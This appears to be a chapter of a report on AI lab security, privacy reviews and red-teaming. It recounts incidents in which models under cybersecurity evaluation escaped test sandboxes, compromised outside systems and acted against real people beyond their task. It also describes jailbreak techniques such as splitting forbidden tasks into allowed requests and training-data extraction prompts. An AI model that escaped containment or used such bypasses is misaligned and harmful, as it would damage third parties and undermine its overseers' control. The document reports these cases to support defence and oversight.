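Outside researchers have found memory flaws in Microsoft's products as well. Microsoft based its shared-document example on cases reported by Johann Rehberger, who first found the problem, and by Håkon Måløy and Gal Zror. By June 2026, its Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant was screening memories for malicious instructions before saving them and recording memory changes in a log that customers' security teams can search. Microsoft also designed Copilot to check that an explicit request to save a memory matches what the user wanted. Microsoft did not say when the researchers reported the flaws or when it fixed them, so outsiders can't work out how long customers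 were exposed.

### Protecting the weights

Model weights are a lab's most valuable files, and Microsoft says they need the same protection as source code. Google's *Risk Self Assessment* asks companies whether they have a complete inventory of their models and datasets, and whether they can detect and prevent unauthorised copying. The inventory matters because a lab saves many checkpoints during training, and a thief needs only one unprotected checkpoint.

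Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* describes ASL-3 protections, a set of controls the company applies to models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" at stealing model weights, but it does not promise any specific level of protection against future attackers.

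During 2026 the lab reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights, which leaves fewer accounts that an attacker could hijack to reach them. It also set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, which makes it harder for a thief who gets in to send out a very large file.

It makes more sense to require weight protection as soon as the weights exist than to wait until release, because a thief can steal the model before then. OpenAI did something like this with Astra when it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security controls. Checking again before launch is still worthwhile, because serving a model to millions of people usually means copying its weights onto many more machines.

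How much security is enough for release is still a matter of judgement. Anthropic has given itself until July 2027 to complete a strong majority of a long list of improvements, and in October 2026 it added physical security at its data centres. In May it doubted that it could move its work onto isolated networks within one to two years, but by October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It continues to release models during this work.

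### Test environments

A lab also has to secure the systems where it tests models. In the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, models undergoing internal cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's products and customer data were not affected, according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

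OpenAI had earlier chances to notice the problem. In late May, one of its teams saw a model using the internet without permission. On 5 July, after an outage, the company opened a security incident, and by 8 July it had rebuilt the affected internal tool. But the leaders handling the outage did not know how significant the earlier observation was, so OpenAI resumed the tests without dealing with the wider problem. It discovered the rest of the problem after a security alert on 19 July. OpenAI later concluded that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. At the time, it was monitoring many of its other training runs and agents, but not these evaluations.

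OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500, had led to unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations. An outside partner's test environment had an internet connection that neither company knew was open. The earliest incident dated from April, and Anthropic found all three on 24 July. The two organisations it had reached had not noticed the incidents.

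In August the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that agents in one of its tests had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. CyberScoop reported that the institute had intentionally allowed internet access, so closing accidental gaps would not have prevented the incident.

The organisations made broadly similar changes. OpenAI is building more isolated sandboxes and now requires monitoring of all training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Anthropic paused its cybersecurity evaluations and built a classifier that blocks attempts to leave the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous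 capabilities* (2026) describes tightening internet access, monitoring tests as they run and reconsidering their design. The institute resumed most of its evaluations around the start of October.

Anthropic has also asked organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify that the environment is sealed before every evaluation. It asks them to confirm that the task can be solved, because a model with an impossible task is more likely to look for a way around it. It also asks them to tell the model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access." Anthropic had told its own models that they did not have access, which was false, and they often mistook real systems for part of the exercise.

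Better instructions take little effort and probably help, but in *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) the Australian government cautions against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends limiting agents' permissions, using credentials that expire quickly and rehearsing emergency shutdowns.

Labs still need these controls even if they test the model first. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present." It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution. Labs need a secure place to run these tests too.

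## How privacy is reviewed

Security reviewers try to keep personal data away from people who shouldn't see it. Privacy reviewers also check whether the lab should have the data, how it may use it and how long it may keep it. A lab with secure servers can still fail a privacy review, for example by training a model on medical questions that users thought nobody would read.

The best evidence about how labs review privacy comes from regulators in Italy and Canada, who questioned OpenAI at length about the first versions of ChatGPT. It is therefore a better guide to how OpenAI handled privacy in 2022 and 2023 than to how labs handle it now.

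### The European rule on impact assessments

Article 35 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets out when organizations must carry out a data protection impact assessment. It singles out new technologies and expressly covers large-scale use of sensitive information, such as health records or political opinions. A model trained on much of the public web will probably need an assessment.

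In the assessment, the organisation must describe the processing and its purpose, judge whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks to people and the measures that will reduce them. It must also review the assessment when the risk changes. For example, a lab might need to do this when it adds a memory feature to a chatbot.

Most assessments never reach a regulator. Article 36 requires an organisation to consult one only if the risk would still be high after the planned safeguards. The regulator then has eight weeks to give written advice, can take six more for a complex case, and can pause the deadline while it waits for information. It can also forbid the processing. Because consultation can delay a launch by more than three months, a lab in a hurry has a reason to rate its remaining risk as moderate, which lets it launch without telling the regulator.

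OpenAI began its first privacy assessment of ChatGPT with outside lawyers on 11 January 2023, six weeks after launching the product on 30 November 2022, according to the company's defence as summarised in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), a decision by Italy's data protection authority. OpenAI completed a first draft on 24 February and updated it on 19 May. A court has since annulled the decision on jurisdictional grounds, but the January and February dates come from OpenAI's own account.

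OpenAI said that it had released ChatGPT as a research preview, had not expected it to become a major consumer service, and came under the GDPR only once people in the EU began using it as one. Few people predicted how popular ChatGPT would become, but OpenAI knew long before the launch that it had trained the model on a huge amount of web text, and it could have assessed its use of that text earlier.

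Other companies have also been late with impact assessments. In July 2026 the Garante fined the company behind Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, €158,000. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* lists a late impact assessment and weak protections for children among the violations.

### The steps of a review

Reviewers first list the personal data that the product touches. For a chatbot, this includes training data, prompts, uploaded files, saved memories, logs, and any data the lab passes to suppliers or connected apps. Training data is usually the largest item. More than 99% of the text used for the first stage of training GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came from the public web, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). OpenAI removed some kinds of websites from this text, but not social media or sites aimed at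 children.

A privacy review also has to cover people who have never used the product. Someone whose former partner complained about them on a forum may be in the training data without knowing it, and without an account or privacy settings. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, objected that OpenAI's privacy policy, as it stood in March 2023, told users about their data but gave non-users no information.

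**Each use of the data needs a purpose and a legal basis.** OpenAI relied on its contract with users as the basis for providing ChatGPT and on "legitimate interests" as the basis for training. To rely on legitimate interests under the GDPR, a company must show that it has a genuine interest, that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and that people's rights do not outweigh it. Canadian private-sector privacy law relies much more on consent, so a training run that is lawful in the EU might be unlawful in Canada.

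The team then decides how long to keep user data and what the default settings will be. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it deleted conversations within 30 days if a user closed the account or turned off chat history, with exceptions for fraud and legal matters. It kept conversations used for training for up to three years, after filtering them and separating them from accounts. Defaults matter because many people never open the settings page. Quebec's regulator concluded that the province's law required ChatGPT to have training on users' chats off by default.

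Reviewers also need to test whether people can exercise their rights to see, correct and delete their data. This is fairly easy with an account record, but a model has no record for each person. OpenAI says that training spreads the influence of any one piece of text across billions of weights, and that it cannot yet reverse this. If someone asks for deletion and OpenAI can verify that the information is theirs, it blocks the information from ChatGPT's answers and filters it out of later training. To correct an error, OpenAI may first try further training, and it can now also prompt the model to look the person up on the web.

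These methods work badly for people with common names. If OpenAI cannot tie a passage to the person asking, for instance through an email address or phone number, it will say only whether the name appears in the training data. This is reasonable because the passage may be about someone else. A useful test would include a requester with a common name, such as John Smith, and one with an unusual name.

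Finally, someone records the remaining risks and accepts them on the company's behalf. Under the GDPR, the data protection officer advises but has no veto. However, the law forbids the company to dismiss or penalise the officer for doing the job. Anthropic's policy gives its Responsible Scaling Officer less formal protection.

### Testing for memorised data

A model can repeat parts of its training text word for word, including personal data such as phone numbers. This also affects the model's legal status in the EU. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection regulators, said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data is insignificant.

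Testers can plant a secret and look for it later. In *The Secret Sharer* (2019), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues added invented sentences containing random numbers to training text. They then ranked every number that could have filled the gap by how likely the trained model found it, and calculated the secret's "exposure":

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the planted secret)

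A nine-digit number has a billion possibilities. If the model has learned nothing about the planted number, that number will typically rank near the middle, giving an exposure of about 1. If it ranks first, the exposure is about 30, and an attacker may be able to recover it. The method is precise because testers know what they are looking for. But they must plant the secrets before training, so a privacy team that arrives a month before launch cannot use it.

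Labs can also test with real training text. Google (2025) gave its open model Gemma 3 50 tokens, or word fragments, from a training document and checked whether it produced the next 50, exactly or nearly. An automated detector found no personal information in the passages the model had memorised. This is reassuring about things like phone numbers, though a detector may miss a sentence that identifies someone only by description.

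Both tests use fairly cooperative prompts, and attackers can extract more with other prompts. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Milad Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. The model eventually stopped repeating the word and sometimes produced training text instead. For about $200, they extracted more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages, some with personal contact details. ChatGPT had seemed to memorise little under ordinary questioning, so its training as an assistant had hidden the memorisation without removing it.

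Removing duplicates from the training data helps keep a model from reproducing private text. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues (2022) found that models produced a sequence that appeared ten times in the data about 1,000 times more often than one that appeared once. OpenAI says it removes duplicates from its training data.

Memorisation tests don't cover personal information that a model can look up. In the Canadian regulators' tests, GPT-4 with web browsing disclosed more personal information than GPT-3.5 did without it. Memorisation tests also miss false statements about people, such as an invented criminal record, because the model isn't repeating its training data.

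### A worked example: making shared chats searchable

In 2025, ChatGPT users who created a public link to a conversation could also tick a box labelled "Make this chat discoverable", which let search engines list the page. Sharing the link took one click and ticking the box took another, according to *OpenAI Pulls ‘Make Chat Discoverable’ Feature from ChatGPT to Safeguard Privacy* (Constantinescu, 2025). The option looked like a small addition to the existing sharing feature.

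A list of the data involved would have made the privacy risk clearer. People tell chatbots about illnesses and failing marriages, and they paste in CVs and messages from friends, any of which could appear on the searchable page. Search engines would also hold copies that OpenAI could not delete by itself.

OpenAI let ChatGPT chats appear in Google results to help people find useful conversations, according to its security chief, Dane Stuckey, quoted in Malwarebytes' *OpenAI kills “short-lived experiment” where ChatGPT chats could be found on Google* (2025). That purpose was reasonable, but a gallery of conversations that staff had checked and users had approved could have served it with much less risk. Reviewers are supposed to look for such alternatives when they consider whether the processing is necessary.

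The obvious legal basis was the user's consent, which has to be informed. According to press coverage quoted in *ChatGPT users shocked to learn their chats were in Google search results* (David, 2025), a mailing-list post, a warning about search engines appeared below the box in smaller, lighter text. The lab could have shown the screen to 200 people and asked them who could read the chat. If even ten had answered "only my friend", the label would not have been good enough for a product with hundreds of millions of users. The user also could not consent for the friend whose message was in the chat.

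The box was rightly unticked by default. To check deletion, testers could have published a dummy conversation, waited for Google to list it, deleted it, and measured how long the search result stayed up. They should also have compared the feature with OpenAI's help pages. Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won’t show up on Google anymore* reports that one page apparently once said shared links were "not designed to show up in public search results".

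At sign-off, the remaining risk would have been that a small share of users would accidentally publish something very private and have no reliable way to take it back. A careful reviewer would probably have rejected the feature in that form, or allowed it only for conversations in which an automated filter had found no personal details.

The Washington Times (2025) reported that Fast Company, a business magazine, had found nearly 4,500 shared conversations in Google's search results. Some users surely meant to publish theirs, but others had exposed highly personal information. OpenAI first defended the label as "sufficiently clear". On 31 July 2025 it withdrew the feature and began getting the pages removed from search engines. Stuckey said the feature had created "too many opportunities for folks to accidentally share things".

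Three weeks later, Fortune (2025) reported that Google was also listing conversations with xAI's chatbot Grok. One included Grok's instructions for making an illegal drug. After OpenAI's mistake, xAI could have checked for the same problem by searching for its own share links.

### Meta's automated reviews

Large companies change their products constantly, and few of the changes look as important as a new model. In May 2025, NPR reported, based on internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its product risk assessments, which cover privacy and harms to users. Staff had previously done nearly all of them. Under the new process, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision, with a list of risks to deal with before launch.

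Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep using human experts for new and complex issues. NPR's documents suggested that the company was also considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. This is press reporting on a plan, so it does not show how many reviews Meta has automated or how good the results were.

There is a decent case for automation, because a tired reviewer with 40 forms to read may approve them all, while software can apply the same rule every time and leave people more time for the hard cases. But the team that wants to launch also answers the review questions. ChatGPT's search box could easily have passed as low-risk because it was optional, off by default and an extension of an existing feature. The main danger is therefore that the system will classify a high-risk change as low-risk, so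 Meta would need people to recheck a random sample of the changes the system had approved.

A 2019 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission requires Meta, unlike most companies, to review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before launch and to document its decisions.

### The Canadian investigation

The most detailed public account of a lab's privacy work comes from a joint investigation of OpenAI by the privacy regulators of Canada, Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta. They began the investigation in May 2023 and published the results on 6 May 2026. They examined only ChatGPT and the two models behind it when the investigation began, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI had retired both models by the time the report came out.

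The regulators interviewed OpenAI employees in San Francisco, in Canada and online, and received long written submissions from the company's lawyers. They also tested ChatGPT in a laboratory as ordinary users between November 2023 and May 2024, checking the sign-up process, the data export tool and the warnings about mistakes. OpenAI refused to let them examine its systems, citing security, confidentiality and operational reasons. Much of the report therefore relies on what OpenAI told them, including its account of how well its filters worked.

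The regulators accepted that building ChatGPT was an appropriate purpose and that using some conversations to improve it was proportionate. But they found OpenAI's collection of personal information from the web and licensed sources overbroad. The federal, Alberta and British Columbia regulators also found that OpenAI lacked valid consent. OpenAI had argued that people who post on the open internet have lower expectations of privacy. The regulators partly agreed, but said that nobody posting a product review years earlier could have expected it to train a chatbot, and that much of the information about people had been posted by others.

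Two of the findings are about work that OpenAI should have finished before launch. It released the models without a final policy on how long to keep personal information, and it had no schedule for deleting the raw web data, which it stored for as long as it needed to train new models. OpenAI said researchers needed the old data to repeat and audit earlier training runs, which is a real need but could justify keeping almost anything indefinitely.

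OpenAI also had not checked how accurate ChatGPT was about people. Its tests covered nine subjects, including history and mathematics. GPT-4 was 70% to 80% accurate on them, and GPT-3.5 scored about 19 percentage points lower. When the regulators asked for evidence that ChatGPT was accurate about people, OpenAI pointed to an outside study of how often chatbots make things up when summarising a document, which is much easier than describing a person.

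In the chapter on accountability, the Canadian regulators credited OpenAI with a compliance team created during the investigation, an external privacy officer, security procedures and red teaming. They did not mention a privacy impact assessment, so readers cannot tell whether they saw the one OpenAI had given to Italy. They cited an OpenAI co-founder's remark to the press that before launch the model had seemed somewhat more factual and safer than others "according to our limited evaluations". OpenAI did not dispute the remark but said the regulators should not rely on it. The remark is fair evidence that OpenAI compared ChatGPT with its rivals when it should also have asked whether the model was accurate enough to describe real people.

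OpenAI disagreed with the findings and said that it complied with the laws in most respects. It also described changes it had made for newer models. The main one was a tool that masks names, phone numbers and other identifying details of private individuals before training. OpenAI said the tool found 98% to 99% of the personal information in a public benchmark and wrongly flagged 3% to 6% of the text. OpenAI had first trained the tool on a small part of that benchmark, which probably improved the results. Even a 1% miss rate would leave a lot of personal information in a dataset of trillions of words, and OpenAI still keeps the unfiltered originals.

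OpenAI has also started measuring how accurate its models are about people. In one test without web access, several of its models averaged 41%. In another test, which asked for biographies of notable people, OpenAI reported a hallucination rate of 3.7% for GPT-5-Thinking without web access and 1.0% with it. The two tests are not directly comparable, and notable people are the easiest to get right because so much has been written about them.

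The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) lists what OpenAI promised. Within three months, it would warn people using ChatGPT without an account that it might review their chats and use them for training. Within six months, by early November 2026, it would make data exports easier to read and report on its controls over old datasets. It would also test a safeguard for the children of public figures and send the regulators quarterly evidence until it had met every commitment.

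These promises differ from the regulators' first recommendations, which included ending the collection of training data from social media and discussion forums. The federal regulator still declared the complaint "well-founded and conditionally resolved", meaning that OpenAI had broken the law but that its changes would settle the matter if it carried them out. Alberta and British Columbia found that OpenAI had not obtained, and could not obtain, the consent their laws require for scraped data. Quebec left consent and retention unresolved, and none of the four regulators announced a fine.

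The federal decision is pragmatic, and it probably got more from OpenAI than a long court case would have. But it means a lab could release a product without the required checks, use it for years, and settle the matter after replacing the models.

### Regulators and launch dates

In Italy, an emergency order worked much faster than a fine. On 30 March 2023 the data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned ChatGPT from processing Italians' data, and OpenAI took the service offline there. By 28 April, OpenAI reported that it had published a fuller privacy notice, let people object to training on their data, and added an age question at sign-up.

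In November 2024 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, fined OpenAI €15 million. It alleged, among other things, that OpenAI had not identified a legal basis before training and had not reported the March 2023 data exposure to the Garante. OpenAI had reported the exposure to the Irish authority. On 18 March 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision without examining whether the allegations were true.

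The court's reason was that the Garante no longer had jurisdiction. A company based in one EU country answers mainly to that country's regulator, and the Irish regulator had recognised OpenAI's Dublin company as its European base in February 2024. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date. The court disagreed because the Garante had not made its final decision by then. PPC Land notes that other European regulators had already sent their OpenAI files to Ireland. The judgment does not clear OpenAI of the Italian allegations, which the Irish regulator could in principle still take up.

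Regulators have more influence over a product before it launches. Google opened its chatbot Bard to users in the United States and Britain in March 2023 and planned to bring it to the EU in mid-June. The Irish regulator said it had received neither a detailed briefing nor an impact assessment, Politico reported, and Google postponed the launch. Bard launched in the EU on 13 July, after Google had given users more information and changed their privacy controls. Google also agreed to report back to the regulator after three months.

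The delay lasted only about a month, but it led Google to make changes before Europeans started using the product. In June 2024 Meta likewise held back its AI assistant in Europe after the Irish regulator asked it to postpone training on Europeans' public posts. Meta released the assistant there in March 2025.

The regulator can also investigate after a launch. In September 2024 the Irish authority opened an inquiry into whether Google had needed to carry out an impact assessment before training PaLM 2, a model that had powered Bard. In February 2026 it opened another into X, the social network that offers the chatbot Grok, over sexualised images of real people that users had made with Grok. That inquiry is examining, among other things, whether X carried out the impact assessment the law requires.

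## How red teams test a model and its safeguards

Red teams attack the product itself, whereas privacy reviewers work mostly from documents, such as data inventories and written assessments. Labs focus most red teaming on a few serious kinds of misuse, especially hacking and biological weapons. They use the results to fix the safeguards and decide whether the model is ready for release.

In the best-documented recent case, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 after a large red-teaming campaign. Three days later, it took the model offline worldwide because Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards and the US government had intervened.

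### How a campaign is organised

A red-team campaign starts with the lab's threat models. Staff pick the harms that matter most and turn them into tasks with a clear end point, so people can agree on whether an attack worked. For Fable 5, Anthropic wrote hacking tasks that included exploiting vulnerabilities, making ransomware and taking over a target system. It kept them easy enough that two older models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, could usually finish them. Fable 5 had more than enough skill for these tasks, so if it failed one, its safeguards had probably stopped it.

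The lab also needs attackers, including some who know the subject and some who are good at manipulating models. Subject knowledge matters because a layperson can't tell a working weapon recipe from one that only looks plausible. OpenAI maintains a Red Teaming Network of outside experts. Before it released GPT-4o in 2024, more than 100 outside red teamers, who spoke 45 languages between them, tested successive snapshots of the model over several months. The 2026 campaigns rely more on specialist companies and automated attackers, probably because labs now worry about agents carrying out hacking jobs with many steps.

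Next, the lab decides which checkpoint and safeguards the attackers will test. The UK AI Security Institute got the final launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards, while most of the private companies attacked Opus 4.8 with very similar ones. Using a stand-in model can let outsiders start before the new model is finished, but it is an imperfect copy because any classifier that reads a model's internal activity is specific to that model.

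Red teams may also have to adapt their attacks when a lab updates its safeguards. Trajectory Labs, a red-teaming company, broke an earlier version of Anthropic's safeguards and then spent five days adapting its method to the launch version. If it had given up after the update, Anthropic might have concluded that the update had fixed the problem.

Labs can give red teamers more feedback than a real attacker gets, as OpenAI did with Astra. This partly makes up for their limited time, since a red team has days or weeks and real attackers can keep trying for as long as the model is available. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) explains why developers test safeguards both separately and together. Separate tests show which safeguard is weak, and combined tests can reveal failures caused by interactions between safeguards that work well alone.

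Someone then has to grade the attempts, though a program can do some of this. In its automated tests of Fable 5.1, the next version, Anthropic checks whether the attacker actually reached the goal, such as encrypting a victim's files in a closed test environment.

Other cases need judgement. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1, sent more than 6,500 requests and reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic read the transcripts and decided that its policy allowed the work in one of them. In the other ten, the testers had split a forbidden task into requests that were each allowed. Six of those sessions produced no working exploit, and the other four produced one only with help from a second, weaker model. Anthropic therefore reported that nobody had got a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. This is accurate, but a real attacker could also use a second model, and Anthropic was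 grading a test of its own model.

After grading, the lab fixes what it can, and may train the model to refuse more reliably or improve the classifiers. For Fable 5's classifiers, Anthropic collected examples of harmful hacking conversations and added variations that imitated the jailbreaks it feared most. It then ran several rounds of automated attacks against the classifiers, adding the attacks to the training data each round.

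Retesting should include the original attack, new variations on it, and a set of harmless requests, because a classifier that blocked everything would pass the first two. The lab also needs a standard for when to stop testing. Anthropic expected Fable 5's classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and planned to update them quickly if someone published a universal jailbreak.

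### Four ways to find failures

Labs combine several kinds of red teaming because each has a different weakness.

| Method | Coverage | Cost | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Knows the safeguards well, but may share the designers' blind spots | Staff time, often at the expense of other projects | Can start early and retest a fix the same day |
| Contracted experts | Deep but narrow, since each company gets a few tasks | Fees for days or weeks of skilled work | Days to weeks, plus time to arrange access |
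| Jailbreak bounty | Many people with different ideas | Prizes, plus staff to check submissions | Weeks, with unpredictable effort |
| Automated attacker | A great many attempts, but only at tasks someone has set up | Mostly computing time | Hours, and easy to repeat after each fix |

Automated attackers are best for comparing models, because the same attacker can be run against each one. Anthropic built one from a helpful-only version of Opus 4.7, gave it up to 400 turns per task, and let it back up and retry whenever a safeguard blocked it. The attacker got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of the tasks, Opus 4.8 to complete 57%, and Fable 5 to complete 5%. This is good evidence that the new safeguards were much stronger than the old ones, but weaker evidence about what a determined person or an attacker using a newer model could do.

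Anthropic also ran two bounties with Gray Swan. In the public one, people attacked Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable's. By 5 June they had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic believes took roughly 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak, but two jailbreaks each worked on a single, simpler task. In the private bounty, people attacked Fable itself, and none of their 2,000 submissions succeeded.

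Attempts in the public contest averaged about 36 seconds each, so many were probably quick variations. Anthropic also acknowledges that participants could not automate their attacks through the developer interface or rewind a conversation after a block, and that identity checks kept the private contest small. The private contest was so hard that Anthropic switched to paying by the hour to keep people interested. A bounty that pays only for success becomes less attractive as the safeguards improve, which is when the lab most needs skilled people to keep trying.

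The contracted experts had mixed results. 10a Labs, another red-teaming company, spent about 20 hours trying to get ransomware and failed. A partner that Anthropic does not name tried 30 published jailbreaks, and Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful requests. But Trajectory Labs got the stand-in model to exploit a vulnerability in the Firefox browser.

The AI Security Institute got further against Fable 5 itself. Within a few hours, its red teamers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to take several malicious steps in a row but could not reliably get it to complete a long task. They were still working on this when Anthropic released the model.

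A few skilled people at the institute made more progress in three days than the public made in 100,000 attempts at the bounty. The comparison is only rough, because the institute counted answers to single questions and the bounty required a finished task. Still, Anthropic could have prepared for the published jailbreaks that failed, while the institute invented its own. A sensible lab would use automated attackers to find the easy failures, fix those, and then have its experts test the improved version.

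### The classifier trade-off

A classifier can make two kinds of mistake, and each has its own rate:

false-positive rate = harmless requests blocked ÷ all harmless requests

false-negative rate = harmful requests let through ÷ all harmful requests

A lab can lower the false-negative rate by blocking requests that are probably harmless but resemble dangerous ones, though this produces more false positives. Anthropic calls this extra blocking a safety margin. It also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier may reach only the harmless material in the margin.

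Suppose that a classifier sees 1,000,000 harmless requests and 1,000 harmful ones. The rates below are invented.

| | Narrow margin | Wide margin |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 0.5% | 3% |
| False-negative rate | 10% | 1% |
| Harmless requests blocked | 5,000 | 30,000 |
| Harmful requests let through | 100 | 10 |

The wide margin stops 90 more harmful requests and blocks 25,000 more harmless ones, or about 278 for each extra harmful request. Because harmless requests are so much more common, they make up about 97% of everything the wide-margin classifier blocks. Blocking that many harmless requests is well worth it if the harmful request would help someone shut down a power grid, but not if it would reveal a bug that any free scanner can find.

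Attackers can also try repeatedly, which raises their odds of getting through. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would produce at least one success about 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real attempts are not independent. A prompt that fails once will often fail again, and the lab may close the account, but a skilled attacker learns from each block. A lab therefore can't assume that a classifier with a low false-negative rate on a fixed set of questions will stop a patient attacker, so it also needs red teams.

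Anthropic made Fable 5's margin much larger than in any earlier launch. In tests on ExploitBench, a benchmark of hacking skill, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs. On average, however, they flagged a run only after 27 turns, and an attacker might be able to use what the model had produced by then.

The downside for ordinary users is harder to see in the published figures. On Anthropic's consumer site, Fable 5 refused only 0.49% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. But when a classifier blocks a request, it usually goes to Opus 4.8, a weaker model, which may answer it. Counting refusals can therefore miss harmless requests that were blocked and then answered by the weaker model.

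These switches were common enough that Anthropic soon reduced them. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) reports that an update cut biology-related switches by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, mainly helping people with everyday questions such as how to read a lab result. Either the original margin was much wider than necessary, or Anthropic ran out of time to make the classifier more precise before launch. A lab that announces such a cut should also report how many more harmful requests now get through.

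### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differed only in their safeguards, as did the later 5.1 models. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. In the month before launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). This late increase suggests that the safeguards were among the last parts of the release to be ready.

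Anthropic launched the model knowing that people could get past some of its defences. The system card reported the AI Security Institute's jailbreak and described breaking the safeguards as extremely difficult but not impossible. Shortly after the launch, someone publicly claimed to have jailbroken the model through prompting. Anthropic denied that this was a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

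The Amazon finding had much larger consequences. Amazon's researchers bypassed the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The safeguards were supposed to block this kind of help, so Amazon had grounds for concern. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the result more starkly, as information about how to conduct a cyberattack. DeepLearning.AI disclosed that its founder, Andrew Ng, sits on Amazon's board.

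Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #173* reports that Amazon told the government about the problem. Officials then called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and later complained that he had tried to explain why a shutdown was unnecessary and had not taken the problem seriously enough. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

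On 12 June, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. DeepLearning.AI called this the first time a government had caused a company to suspend general access to a model, although Italy had forced ChatGPT offline within its borders in 2023.

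The government cited national security, fearing that hostile actors could jailbreak the models and use them maliciously. This fear was reasonable. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. An official who learned of one weakness in the safeguards could not be sure that it was the only one, or that it allowed only minor misuse.

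Anthropic considered the bypass minor. When it repeated the work with other models, several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. In its view, the bypass had given the researchers access only to routine defensive work, which the classifiers block as a safety margin, and not to the skills that made Mythos dangerous.

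Mowshowitz thought the government was asking for the impossible, because nobody can separate offensive from defensive security skills so finely. A lab could stop trying to block such requests or make the model worse at coding in general.

The talks took more than two weeks. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own account, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were that strong, it is hard to see why the model had to stay offline for 19 days.

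The 99% figure covers one technique, so it does not show how often the classifier would stop other attacks. Anthropic also admitted that the new classifier blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which partly supports Mowshowitz. Within days, some users complained that Fable 5 had become worse.

Anthropic has since relaxed the rule that led to the dispute. Any user of Fable 5.1, released in September, can use it to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Anthropic still blocks searching for them in compiled programs, which attackers more often have to work with. Amazon's researchers had mostly got Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities. The change is consistent with Anthropic's claim that this work was low-risk, but it isn't independent evidence for the claim, because Anthropic made both.

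The evidence supports Anthropic's view of how much harm this bypass could do, but Anthropic ran the comparison with weaker models after the order took effect. The government had to act on a large, technically competent company's report of working exploit code. A brief pause for testing would have been easy to defend, but an order that applied to a Canadian engineer in San Francisco and not to an American criminal is much harder to defend.

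### Anthropic's severity criteria

Part of the trouble was that Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak was. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic proposed four criteria, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It published a fuller draft in early July, with a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale that runs from CJS-0, for informational findings, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

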